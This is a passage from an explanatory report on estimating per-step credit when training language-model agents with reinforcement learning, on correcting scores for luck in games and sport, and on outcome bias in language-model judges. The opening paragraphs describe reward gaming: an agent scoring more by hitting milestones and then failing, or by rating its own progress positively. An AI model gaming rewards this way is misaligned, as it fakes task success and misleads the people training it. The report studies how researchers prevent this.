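Attempts to make the score more informative can also introduce bias. Fu and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for each milestone on a known route may score more by reaching many milestones and then failing than by finding a shortcut to the goal. To fix this, they give full credit for every milestone once the agent reaches the goal.

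Wang and colleagues had the agent assess its own progress at every step and added 0.1 to the final score for each positive assessment. With this bonus at full weight, a failed 20-step run assessed positively at every step would score 2, while a successful run with neutral assessments would score 1. Keeping the bonus would have biased the final policy away from completing the task, so they introduced it gradually and phased it out before training ended.

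## Estimating what a single step contributed

GRPO gives every step of a run the same score and relies on many runs to separate good steps from bad ones. A trainer may need fewer runs if it can estimate each step's advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), directly. Several methods do this from final results alone. They differ mainly in what they compare the step with.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

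An agent that attempts a task eight times often lands in the same situation more than once, such as the same page of a web shop. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used these repeats to score individual steps. Their method, GiGPO, collects every visit to a situation across the eight runs and records the discounted return that followed each visit. The step's score is

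*A*ˢ = (return after this visit − average return after all visits) / *F*,

where *F* is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. GiGPO then adds this step score to GRPO's score for the whole run.

In an example from the paper, an agent on a page of search results clicks the second item, which is wrong. It then goes back, clicks the first item, which is right, and buys it. In another run, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. Suppose the successful run takes four steps and each step of delay reduces the reward by 5%. The returns after the three clicks are then 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right item and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. GiGPO ranks the three clicks correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

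The comparison adds almost nothing in a situation that every run passes through once. If all eight runs of the database move reach step 4 in the same state, GiGPO compares the same eight results as GRPO and gets the same score, apart from the discount. The comparison helps in situations that only some runs reach. Suppose four of the eight runs succeed, three find a full disk at step 10, and one of those three recovers and succeeds. GRPO compares the recovery with the 50% success rate across all eight runs, while GiGPO also compares it with the 33% success rate among the three that found a full disk.

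Feng and colleagues trained two small language models on text-based household chores and in a simulated web shop. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 86.1% of the chores after GiGPO training and 72.8% after GRPO training. In the shop, the figures were 67.4% and 56.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.6 points higher on the chores and 9.1 points higher in the shop with GiGPO than with GRPO. GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

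More than 65% of the household situations recurred during training, some because the untrained agent kept returning to them. Later in training, the agent visited most situations six to eight times, which suggests that the eight runs had become nearly identical. The step comparison then mostly repeats the whole-run score. If no situation recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

GiGPO matches situations by what the agent observes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that identical observations can follow different histories. Two runs of the database move may look the same at step 16 although only one has a working backup. If chance decided which run has the backup, the difference adds only noise. But if the runs that tested the backup also tend to check the copies more carefully, the comparison credits careful checking with some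 of the backup's benefit, and adding more runs would not remove this error. HGPO, a 2026 method, reduces the problem by also matching the earlier steps.

### How far to trust the comparison

GiGPO gives the step comparison the same weight in every situation, even where later events decided the result. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how this goes wrong.

In the first, an agent has to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in the "three meat" flavour. Two runs reach the same product page and correctly click that flavour. One run completes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other browses more pages and takes 23. GiGPO scores the same correct click at 3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. The discount explains the gap. A success was worth 10 points, so if the click came at step 6 in both runs, the discounted returns differ by 10 × 0.95² − 10 × 0.95¹⁷ = 4.84,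 which is the difference between the two scores.

In the other example, the agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four runs it washes the pot at the same sink, which does nothing to cool it. One run succeeds because of later steps, and GiGPO scores the washing there at +4.13. It scores the washing in the three failed runs at −0.74 each. The scores add up to +1.91, so on balance training makes the useless washing more likely.

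AdaStep multiplies the step score by a weight *w*, which it calculates separately for each situation. Let *R* be the return after one visit, *X* = *R* − *V* the step score before any scaling, and *A* = *Q* − *V* the true advantage of the action. The best weight brings *wX* as close as possible to *A* on average, so it minimises

E[(*wX* − *A*)²] = *w*²E[*X*²] − 2*w*E[*XA*] + E[*A*²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = E[*XA*]/E[*X*²]. The denominator is the variance of the returns, Var(*R*). For any given action, *X* averages to *A*, so the numerator equals E[*A*²], which is the variance of *Q* across the actions the agent takes. The weight is therefore Var(*Q*)/Var(*R*), the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains.

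Nobody can observe *Q*, but the law of total variance gets round this. It splits the variation in returns into variation between actions and variation among visits with the same action:

Var(*R*) = Var(*Q*) + E[Var(*R* | *a*)].

Substituting for Var(*Q*) gives

*w* = 1 − E[Var(*R* | *a*)] / Var(*R*),

and a trainer can estimate both of these variances from the recorded runs. (In practice AdaStep has to estimate *V* from the same visits, but this changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.) The weight is 1 if the action fully determines the return, and 0 if all actions are equally good.

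At step 4, the agent succeeds in 84% of runs with a backup test and 76% without, so the average variance for a given choice is (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.76 × 0.24)/2 = 0.1584. The total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the step's weight is *w* = 1 − 0.1584/0.16 = 0.01. Luck and the other 19 steps account for the remaining 99% of the variation. AdaStep would almost ignore the step comparison here and fall back on the whole-run score, which limits the noise but doesn't make the test's small effect easier to detect.

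With AdaStep, the correct click scores 1.07 in the short run and 0.35 in the long one. If both successes had the same whole-run score, these figures imply a weight of about 0.15. The long run's step score is still negative, but the positive whole-run score now outweighs it. The useless washing scores 0.86 in the successful run and −0.56 in each failed one. These scores add up to −0.82, so training now discourages the washing, although it still earns credit in the successful run.

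The estimated weight is too high when a situation has few visits, because chance alone makes the actions' average returns differ. If two actions were equally good, the true weight would be 0, but the estimate would average 1/7 in situations with eight visits and 1/3 in those with four. Adding more situations of the same size would not remove this bias. AdaStep can estimate the weight only when at least two actions have at least two visits each. Otherwise it sets the weight to 1, which gives the comparison full weight where there is least evidence for it. Wang and colleagues also tried 0 and the average weight, but 1 worked best in both the household and the shop.

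The table shows how many percentage points AdaStep added to GiGPO's success rate.

| Model | Household chores | Web shop | Science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | +2.60 | +0.66 | +9.36 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +4.99 | +1.99 | +2.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +4.95 | +4.82 | +0.54 |

Each figure compares averages over three training runs. The smallest model's gain in the shop is well within the spread between its runs (a standard deviation of 2.2 points), so it could easily be chance. Its 9.36-point gain, from 20.6% to 29.9% success, came on eight simple simulated experiments. In another household test, with unfamiliar tasks and no division by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.23 points.

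There is also more direct evidence that the weights improve the estimates. Wang and colleagues split the recorded visits to 3,666 shop situations in half and compared step scores from one half with the actions' average returns in the other. AdaStep's squared error was about a third lower than GiGPO's.

### Restarting from the middle of a plan

A trainer who can restore an earlier situation can restart the agent there instead of waiting for it to return. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, restarted a language model from intermediate points in its solutions to maths problems. From each point they sampled nine new continuations and used the share that reached the right answer as the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value just after it minus the value just before it. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success.

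These estimates are noisy but unbiased. When the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a typical error of 17 percentage points (√(0.25/9)), but the errors average out over many updates. The usual alternative is to train a second neural network to predict values. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared such a network's predictions with true values measured from 256 continuations at each point, and found that its errors were often systematic. The network often rated hopeless positions as promising, and for most of training it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

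The new continuations remove the luck of earlier steps from the comparison, but luck in later steps still affects it. Measuring the four-point advantage of the backup test to within about two points would take 736 continuations from just before the test and 736 from just after it. Estimating is easier near the end of a plan, when less can still go wrong. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, where their estimation errors shrank as the solution progressed.

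The extra work grows quickly with the length of the plan. Running nine continuations from the start of every step adds 9 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 1,890 steps for a 20-step run and 7,380 for a 40-step run. For maths problems, the extra work was manageable. Training iterations took up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion, but each iteration improved the models more. The larger model matched the standard method's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and the smaller model did so in about one-third.

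Restarting from a given step is unusually easy in maths, because the whole situation is text that the trainer can feed back to the model. To restart the database move at step 12, a trainer would need exact copies of both servers and of every program that uses them. Nobody can restore a situation in which the agent has already emailed a customer. Feng and colleagues rejected making fresh attempts from every situation because it would take too much computation for agents. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to later methods that rely on extra sampling.

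### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives a step credit if knowing the outcome makes it more likely that the agent took that step. The paper defines *h*(*a* | *s*, outcome) as the probability that the agent took action *a* in state *s*, given that the run later reached the outcome. The credit depends on the ratio of *h* to the action's ordinary probability, π(*a* | *s*). If the action had nothing to do with the outcome, the ratio is 1.

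The database agent tests its backup in half of its runs and succeeds in 80% of them. Among the successes, the share with a test is 0.5 × 0.84/0.80 = 52.5%, so the ratio is 0.525/0.5 = 1.05. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantage is *V* × (ratio − 1) = 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, the same answer as comparing success rates. Working backwards saves runs only if the trainer can estimate *h* without counting every situation separately.

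One way to estimate a step's contribution is to train a model to predict the action from the current situation and a later one. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as ordinary supervised learning, but says that how to do it efficiently with limited data is an open problem.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, put the successful outcome into the language model's prompt and recalculate how probable the model finds each action it took. Their method, HCAPO, doesn't require training another model. The recalculation doesn't need situations to repeat, and it took 8.3% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 91.4% of the household chores with HCAPO and 90.8% with GiGPO. In the shop, it succeeded 73.8% of the time with HCAPO, and 72.8% and 75.2% with the two versions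 of GiGPO. These differences are too small to show that either method is better.

HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the run, whereas the true ratio divides it by the action's ordinary probability. Suppose a run has one routine step, which the model takes 99% of the time with or without knowing the outcome, and one key decision, whose probability rises from 30% to 60% once the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 for the routine step and 2 for the decision. Dividing by the average of 99% and 60% gives about 1.25 for the routine step and 0.75 for the decision, which reverses their order.

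The method also can't distinguish sound steps from blunders in a failed run, because it multiplies the ratio by the final score, which is 0. A model that is shown how a run ended may also overrate steps that merely look connected to the ending, as Fischhoff's students did with the facts about the Gurkha war. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the credit depends on the model's ability to reason, which may be a problem for small models.

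GraphHCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, obtains the ratio from Bayes' rule:

*h*(*a* | *s*, success) / π(*a* | *s*) = P(success | *s*, *a*) / P(success | *s*).

If an action always leads to the same next state, the right side equals the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. A step that raises the chance from 25% to 50% has a ratio of 2. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the step's credit. To estimate the chances, it merges all eight runs into one map of situations and works backwards from the successes and failures. A sound step in a failed run can therefore receive credit if it led to a situation from which other runs succeeded.

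After GraphHCA training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 95.7% of the household chores. The best competing method, GraphGPO, which scores steps by their shortest known distance to the goal, reached 91.0%. In the shop, both methods succeeded 81.3% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues changed GraphHCA to rate each situation by its best observed continuation instead of the average one, success on the chores fell to 90.1%. Using the best continuation gives a high rating to a step that leads to one spectacular success and many failures, even though its average result is poor.

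The formula stops working when chance affects what happens next. If the power fails during step 17 of the database move, the chance of success drops sharply, and GraphHCA gives a low score to whatever action the agent was taking. Averaging over more runs doesn't fully correct this, because the formula uses the logarithm of the chance of success. Suppose one action leads to a 50% chance of success, and another leads to a chance of either 96% or 10%, with equal probability. The second action is better on average (53%), but its average logarithm is lower (−1.17, against −0.69 for the first), so GraphHCA would give the worse action a higher score. GraphHCA's tests avoided this problem because the method assumes that each action has a fixed effect.

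### Mixing coarse and fine credit

A trainer who has both a whole-run score and a step score must decide how much to rely on each. AdaStep decides this from the spread of the returns. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (GACA for short) uses the agent's own uncertainty:

*A* = (1 − λ) × whole-run score + λ × step score, with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25*c*, 1).

Here *c* measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, relative to the average response in that run. A typical response has *c* = 1, which gives the step score 75% of the weight. When *c* = 2, the step score gets all the weight. The reasoning is that an agent produces improbable responses mostly when its policy gives several different actions substantial probability, and that the choice of action is more likely to matter in those cases.

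Some evidence supports the first part of this. The researchers picked pairs of moments from 32 household runs and had the agent respond again 32 times at each moment. At the moments with the higher *c*, two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% at the others. But an agent can be confidently wrong. If it skips the backup test in nearly every run, skipping is a highly probable response, so GACA gives the step score less weight there even though skipping is a bad habit.

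On the household chores, GACA reached 96.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, and a version that shuffled the values of *c* among the steps of each run reached 88.5%. The lower score after shuffling suggests that it matters which steps get the larger weights. However, each of these figures seems to come from a single training run, and GiGPO's results for a model of this size had a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points between training runs. The researchers also tested the GACA model every five updates and reported the best result, which favours lucky checkpoints, although the model still scored 96.1% at the end of training.

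### Tests on longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, tested in the same simulated household and shop. The household is now easy for larger models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 completed about 96% of the chores with a suitable prompt and no training on them. Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Feng and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in the shop 66.1% of the time after GRPO training, while Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for the same model and training method. That difference is as large as GiGPO's gain in the shop.

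Yin and colleagues tested GiGPO on harder tasks, in which an agent has to search many documents or web pages to answer a question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model | No training | GRPO | GiGPO | Self-Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemma4-E4B | 23.4 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 39.2 |
| xBench-DeepSearch, Gemma4-E4B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3 8B | 3.6 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 40.6 |
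| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3 32B | 10.8 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |

On GAIA, a set of real-world research questions, the model did worse after GiGPO training than before it. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO did better than GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model but slightly worse with the 8-billion-parameter one. After GiGPO training, the smaller model stopped searching after 6.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 after GRPO, and never opened a document that contained the answer. GiGPO's discount may be part of the reason, because it favours finishing quickly, which helps with shopping tasks, but research often takes longer. However, Yin and colleagues were testing GiGPO as a rival to their own method, and BrowseComp-Plus had only 83 test questions.

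The Self-Credit method has the agent name the turns that produced important evidence whenever it summarises its work. The training program then compares these citations with those from other runs. If at least two successful runs and no failed run cite a similar turn, that turn gets extra credit. If at least two failed runs and no successful run cite it, it gets a larger penalty. Turns cited in both kinds of run get no extra credit. Two searches count as similar if they return largely the same documents, so the situations don't have to match exactly.

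Removing the check against other runs lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 40.6% to 28.9% for the smaller model and from 47.0% to 41.0% for the larger one. Removing only the penalty for turns shared by failed runs lowered it more, to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model learned to keep searching without settling on an answer. An agent's assessment of its own steps was therefore useful mainly when it could be checked against other results.

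### When the plan runs only once

All these methods cost far less than collecting thousands more runs, but most of them need several attempts at the same task.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost in training | After a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Repeated situations | About 0.15% of the time | Can compare only situations the agent returned to |
| AdaStep | Repeated situations, with each action seen at least twice | About 1% more time on credit calculations than GiGPO | Same limit as GiGPO |
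| VinePPO | Situations that the trainer can restore | Iterations up to 2 to 5 times slower | Works if the trainer can restore each situation |
| HCAPO | A model that can judge its own steps | 8.3% of the time | Can rank the steps of a success, but not of a failure |
| GraphHCA | Repeated situations and actions with fixed effects | 0.06% of the time | Same limit as GiGPO |
| GACA | Repeated situations | 0.02% of the time | Same limit as GiGPO |
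| Self-Credit | Similar turns in several runs | Written summaries with citations | Leaves only the agent's own citations |

A company that moves its database once has one path through 20 steps and one result. If the agent never returned to an earlier situation, there is nothing to compare, and a more elaborate formula won't help. The company could restart the move from saved copies of its servers, if the copies are realistic enough. It could also use success rates from other companies' moves, which would reduce the noise but bias the estimate if the companies differ systematically.

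## Correcting a result for luck

A grader who knows how likely a chance event was, and has some idea of how much it mattered, can subtract its effect from the final score even after a single run. The corrected score still depends on the result, but less on luck.

### Subtracting luck at each chance event

The method is a use of *control variates*, a standard statistical technique. As Kim and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, someone who wants the average of a noisy quantity *v* looks for a second quantity *w* that moves with it and whose average, ω, is already known. The corrected quantity is

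*v* − *c*(*w* − ω),

where *c* is a constant. Because *w* − ω averages zero, the correction doesn't change the average of *v*. With the best choice of *c*, it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between *v* and *w*. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, so the grader needs only about a fifth as many results.

When the grader scores a plan, *w* is an estimate of luck. At each chance event, the grader estimates the value of the situation that followed, and compares it with the average over everything that could have happened:

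luck = *V*(after what happened) − Σ *p*(*e*) *V*(after *e*).

Here *p*(*e*) is the probability of each possible event *e*, and *V* is the grader's estimate of value. The corrected score is the final result minus the total luck.

In 2006, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues proved in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that the corrected score is right on average whatever value estimate the grader uses. The first term in the formula averages Σ *p*(*e*) *V*(after *e*), which the second term subtracts, so the luck at each event averages zero for any *V*. A poor estimate adds noise but no bias. If *V* is correct, no other unbiased score that uses the same known odds has less noise.

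### A backgammon endgame

Montgomery (2000), in *Variance Reduction*, works through a backgammon position in which the game ends within two rolls. Blue rolls first and wins immediately with a double, which has a probability of 1/6. Otherwise White rolls and has a probability of 3/4 of winning. Blue's chance of winning is therefore 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%.

A double raises Blue's chance of winning from 37.5% to 100%, so it counts as +62.5 points of luck. Any other roll lowers the chance to 25%, which counts as −12.5 points. After that, Blue gains 75 points of luck if White misses and loses 25 if White wins. If Blue doesn't roll a double and White misses, Blue's result is 100, the total luck is −12.5 + 75 = 62.5, and the corrected result is 100 − 62.5 = 37.5.

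Montgomery repeats the exercise twice, once with rough guesses at the luck (+50 and −10 for the first roll, +45 and −15 for the second) and once with the correct figures reversed, so that good rolls count as bad luck. The last two rows follow from the probabilities.

| What happens | Probability | Plain result | Correct luck | Rough luck | Reversed luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double | 1/6 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 | 162.5 |
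| White misses | 5/24 | 100 | 37.5 | 65 | 162.5 |
| White wins | 15/24 | 0 | 37.5 | 25 | −37.5 |
| Average | | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Standard deviation | | 48.4 | 0 | 16.8 | 96.8 |

With the correct figures, a single game gives the right answer. With the rough figures, one corrected game gives as much information as about eight uncorrected games. With the reversed figures, it takes four corrected games to match one uncorrected game, but enough games still give the right answer.

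The correction is unbiased only if the grader measures luck against the average of the program's valuations after all possible rolls. The program's estimate before the roll may differ from that average, so using it instead can bias the corrected score. In an example from Zare (2000), a program values a position at 0.2, but half of the rolls lead to positions it values at +1 and half to positions it values at −1. Measured against 0.2, the luck is +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2, so the corrected score is 0.2 too high on average. Zare points out that measuring luck this way amounts to adding up each player's errors according to the program. The game's result then has no effect on the corrected score, and the program rates its own play as perfect.

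Zare applied the unbiased version to one match between two programs, Jellyfish and Snowie. Jellyfish won, for a score of +1, but its estimated luck was +0.865. The remaining +0.135 implies that Jellyfish's better play was worth 6.8 percentage points of winning chance. Snowie's analysis of the errors put Snowie ahead by 0.8 percentage points. Zare thought this biased analysis was probably closer to the truth after one match, because the corrected result was still very noisy. Over many matches the noise would shrink, but Snowie's analysis would still be biased toward its own style of play.

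### Poker

In poker, luck can hide large differences in skill. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the forced bet that starts a hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2016) that it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Correcting for the cards alone helps a lot in simpler forms of the game. Zinkevich and colleagues analysed a match with fixed bet sizes between an expert and a program that the expert knew how to beat. After 500 hands, the expert's uncorrected winnings were not clear evidence of an advantage (*p* = 0.23), but the corrected winnings were (*p* < 0.0001).

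AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, also corrects for a program's own random choices. A good poker player has to bluff unpredictably, so programs choose their actions at random with set probabilities. An evaluator who knows those probabilities can treat a bluff on a particular hand as a chance event, like the deal of the cards. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were. In two-player poker with no limit on bets, these corrections cut the standard deviation by 68%, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

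In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used AIVAT to test a program against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. The correction lowered the figure only to 486, so the program had been slightly lucky, but it made the estimate much more certain. The uncorrected result was just over 4 standard deviations from zero, and the corrected one was more than 20. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which makes the estimate as precise as an uncorrected one from about 44 times as many hands (1/0.15²). This made it possible to judge DeepStack's results against individual opponents. Of the eleven professionals who finished a match of 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin.

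The correction can also change who appears to have won. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 88. Correcting the result with AIVAT turned this into a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. An existing method of doing this gave a loss of 98, with a standard error of 85, only slightly lower than with no correction.

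Kim and Sandholm also found that the guarantee that any value estimate will work holds only if the evaluator chooses the estimate before seeing the data. When they adjusted the estimate to fit the 10,000 hands, they could "show" with overwhelming statistical significance that each of the 14 players had won, and also that each had lost. Even when they adjusted it only to minimise the noise, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

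### Expected goals

Nobody knows the exact probability that a football shot will go in, so analysts estimate it from thousands of earlier shots. *Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) describes how these estimates account for the shooter's position, the body part used, and the type of pass and attack. A team's *expected goals* are the sum of these probabilities over its shots.

This is the same correction, with each shot treated as a chance event. A goal from a 10% chance counts as 1 − (1 − 0.1) = 0.1, and a miss counts as 0 − (0 − 0.1) = 0.1. The shots that went in off the goalpost and earned players extra credit would therefore count about the same as the matched shots that bounced out.

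Goals in football are so rare that luck often decides a match. Suppose one team has ten shots and its opponent has five, and every shot has a 10% chance of going in. The first team wins only 48% of the time, draws 35% and loses 18%. Its expected goals, the sum of its shots' chances of going in, are 1.0 against the opponent's 0.5 whatever the result. Brechot and Flepp (2018), in *Dealing with randomness in match outcomes*, found that expected goals predict a team's future performance better than its recent results. They recommend that clubs compare their league position with their rank by expected goals before making decisions.

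Unlike the odds of a dice roll, these estimates can be biased. They describe an average player, so the correction treats good finishing as luck. If a striker scores from 15% of the shots that the model rates at 10%, expected goals will undervalue him however many seasons he plays. But the bias may be small compared with the noise that the correction removes. Over 100 such shots, he would score 15 goals on average instead of the predicted 10, and chance alone typically moves the total by three or four. Davis and Robberechts (2024) note that players find it difficult to outscore their expected goals consistently.

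Expected goals also help separate a coach's bad luck from bad work. In *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, Flepp and Franck (2021) found that teams that dismissed a coach for truly poor play improved more than similar teams that kept theirs. Van Ours found no benefit from replacing a coach in seven seasons of the top Dutch league. Results improved after a replacement, but they improved just as much when the same club had an equally disappointing spell in another season and kept its coach. There were only 31 replacements, so van Ours could have missed a small benefit. Poor results and poor expected goals were equally important in predicting a dismissal, so the clubs seem to have reacted partly to luck.

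### Baselines that use later information

An agent can also learn from its own runs how much luck affects its results. An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew before it acted. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, let the baseline also use information that emerged afterwards.

In their example, Alice joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and their team wins. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, Alice's baseline before the game is 0, because she expects average teammates. With that baseline, everything she did gets a credit of +1, including her mistakes. After the game, she knows how good Megan is, and that Megan's skill had nothing to do with how Alice played. A team with Megan nearly always wins, so the baseline should be close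 to 1 and Alice's credit close to 0.

The method replaces *R* − *V*(*s*) with *R* − *V*(*s*, Φ), where Φ is information from later in the run. Mesnard and colleagues proved that if Φ is independent of the agent's action in state *s*, the average update stays the same and the variance of the advantage estimate can't increase.

Suppose a power cut hits 10% of database moves, whether or not the agent tested its backup. Runs with a test succeed 90% of the time without a power cut and 30% of the time with one, while runs without a test succeed 82% and 22% of the time. The overall success rates are the same as before, 84% and 76%. With the ordinary baseline, a run with a test that fails after a power cut scores 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. If the baseline accounts for the power cut, it is 0.26 for that run, and the score is −0.26. Testing still has an average advantage of +0.04, but the variance of the scores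 falls from 0.160 to 0.128, so training needs about a fifth fewer runs.

Suppose the baseline also includes information that reveals whether the agent tested its backup, such as a later report on the backup's condition. If we ignore the power cut, the baseline becomes 0.84 for runs with a test and 0.76 for runs without one. Each choice is then compared only with itself, so both have an average advantage of zero, and the agent never learns to test its backup, however many runs it makes. Mesnard and colleagues call this "a form of learned helplessness", because the agent attributes everything to chance.

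To keep the summary from revealing the agent's action, the method trains one network to summarise the run and another to guess the action from the summary. Training penalises the first network if its summary makes the guess any better. In a simple test, adding random noise to the reward badly hurt ordinary training but had little effect on this method. The method performed less well when there was almost no noise, because the summary still revealed a little about the action.

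In a harder test, the agent had to pick up a key that earned nothing at the time, collect apples, and then use the key to open a door for 1 point. In each run, every apple was worth either 1 or 10 points at random, which made the reward for the door hard to detect. An ordinary method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method learned to do it quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

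*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer method, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the action had been different but the random events had been the same. On a 100-step task, several other methods matched or beat it when there was no noise, but it beat all of them when noise was high.

### When nobody knows the odds

Corrections based on known odds go wrong if the agent's choices affect those odds and the grader overlooks this. Suppose the agent moves the database during a storm, which raises the risk of a power cut from 10% to 30% and lowers the chance of success from 80% to 68%. A grader who uses the right odds will give such runs an average corrected score of 0.68. One who still assumes 10% will treat the extra power cuts as bad luck and give them 0.80, so moving the database during a storm will seem harmless no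 matter how many runs are graded.

In business, policy and research, a grader often can't list the chance events, let alone give their odds. If a rival launches a similar product in the same month, that may be bad luck, or it may be a response to the company's announcement. A grader who estimates the odds afterwards is prone to hindsight bias, and has the same freedom that let Kim and Sandholm prove that every player had won. A grader can learn the effect of luck from experience without knowing the odds, but this takes many runs.

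Tournament bridge controls for the luck of the deal by playing each deal at several tables and comparing a pair's score only with those of other pairs who held the same cards. A company can similarly test each version of the agent on simulated database moves with the same power cuts, but it can't replay a product launch in the same market.

A grader who knows the odds of only some events can still correct for those, and the score remains unbiased, though the gain may be small. In the database example, correcting for power cuts reduces the standard deviation of a single score only from 0.40 to 0.36, because most of the luck comes from other sources.

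## Language models as graders and as learners from their own results

To correct a score for luck, a grader must be able to tell luck from judgement, and the grader is now often a language model. Language models compare competing answers, score AI agents' work and write notes on what an agent should learn from its last attempt. Much of their training text was written by people, so they may have learned outcome bias from it.

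### Few direct tests

The simplest test would be to show a model the bypass case with each ending, in separate sessions, and compare its ratings. Very few published studies seem to have tested 2026 models this way, and the evidence on older models is mixed.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The first version of the paper included legal judgements affected by *moral luck*, meaning praise or blame for things outside a person's control. Where people showed an effect, the models tended to show a bigger one. Nakayashiki (2026) notes in *Lessons from Luck* that the models' effects were much larger than people's in an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility.

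Some of the exaggeration comes from the models' answers varying less than people's. If a model showed the same gap as people but its answers varied half as much, its effect in standard deviations would be twice as large. Asking the model again also achieves little, because its answers are nearly identical and share the same bias.

The language model that imitated participants in the *Twin-2K-500* survey showed no significant gap, but this does not rule out outcome bias. The survey gave a lower risk in the version where the patient died, so a model that judged only by the risk should have rated that version higher.

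*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites newer evidence of hindsight bias from Matsuura and colleagues, who found that models' judgements of clinical timelines shifted when the models were also shown what happened later. Some of that shift could be legitimate learning, because later symptoms can reveal what was wrong earlier.

### Broken reasoning with a correct answer

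*Fallacy oversight* is a related fault in which a judge overlooks bad reasoning because the final answer is right. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for language-model judges that covers 12 biases, including fallacy oversight but not outcome bias. The fallacy-oversight test uses 500 maths and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one clearer than the other, and then rewrote an answer so that the reasoning was wrong but the conclusion stayed the same.

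Six judges scored between 91.7% and 98.5% in Ye and colleagues' test. The score is the share of verdicts that stay the same, which is an odd measure here because a judge should change its verdict if the answer it preferred becomes nonsense. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test in October 2026 with two judges from 2024 and five current ones. In their version, the clearer answer has the broken reasoning and a changed verdict counts as correct, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

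| Judge | Chose the clearer answer before the change | Changed its verdict | Oversight, published measure | Oversight, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 test) | 86% | 62% | 35% | 24% |
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 99% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 89% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 93% | 4% | 4% |
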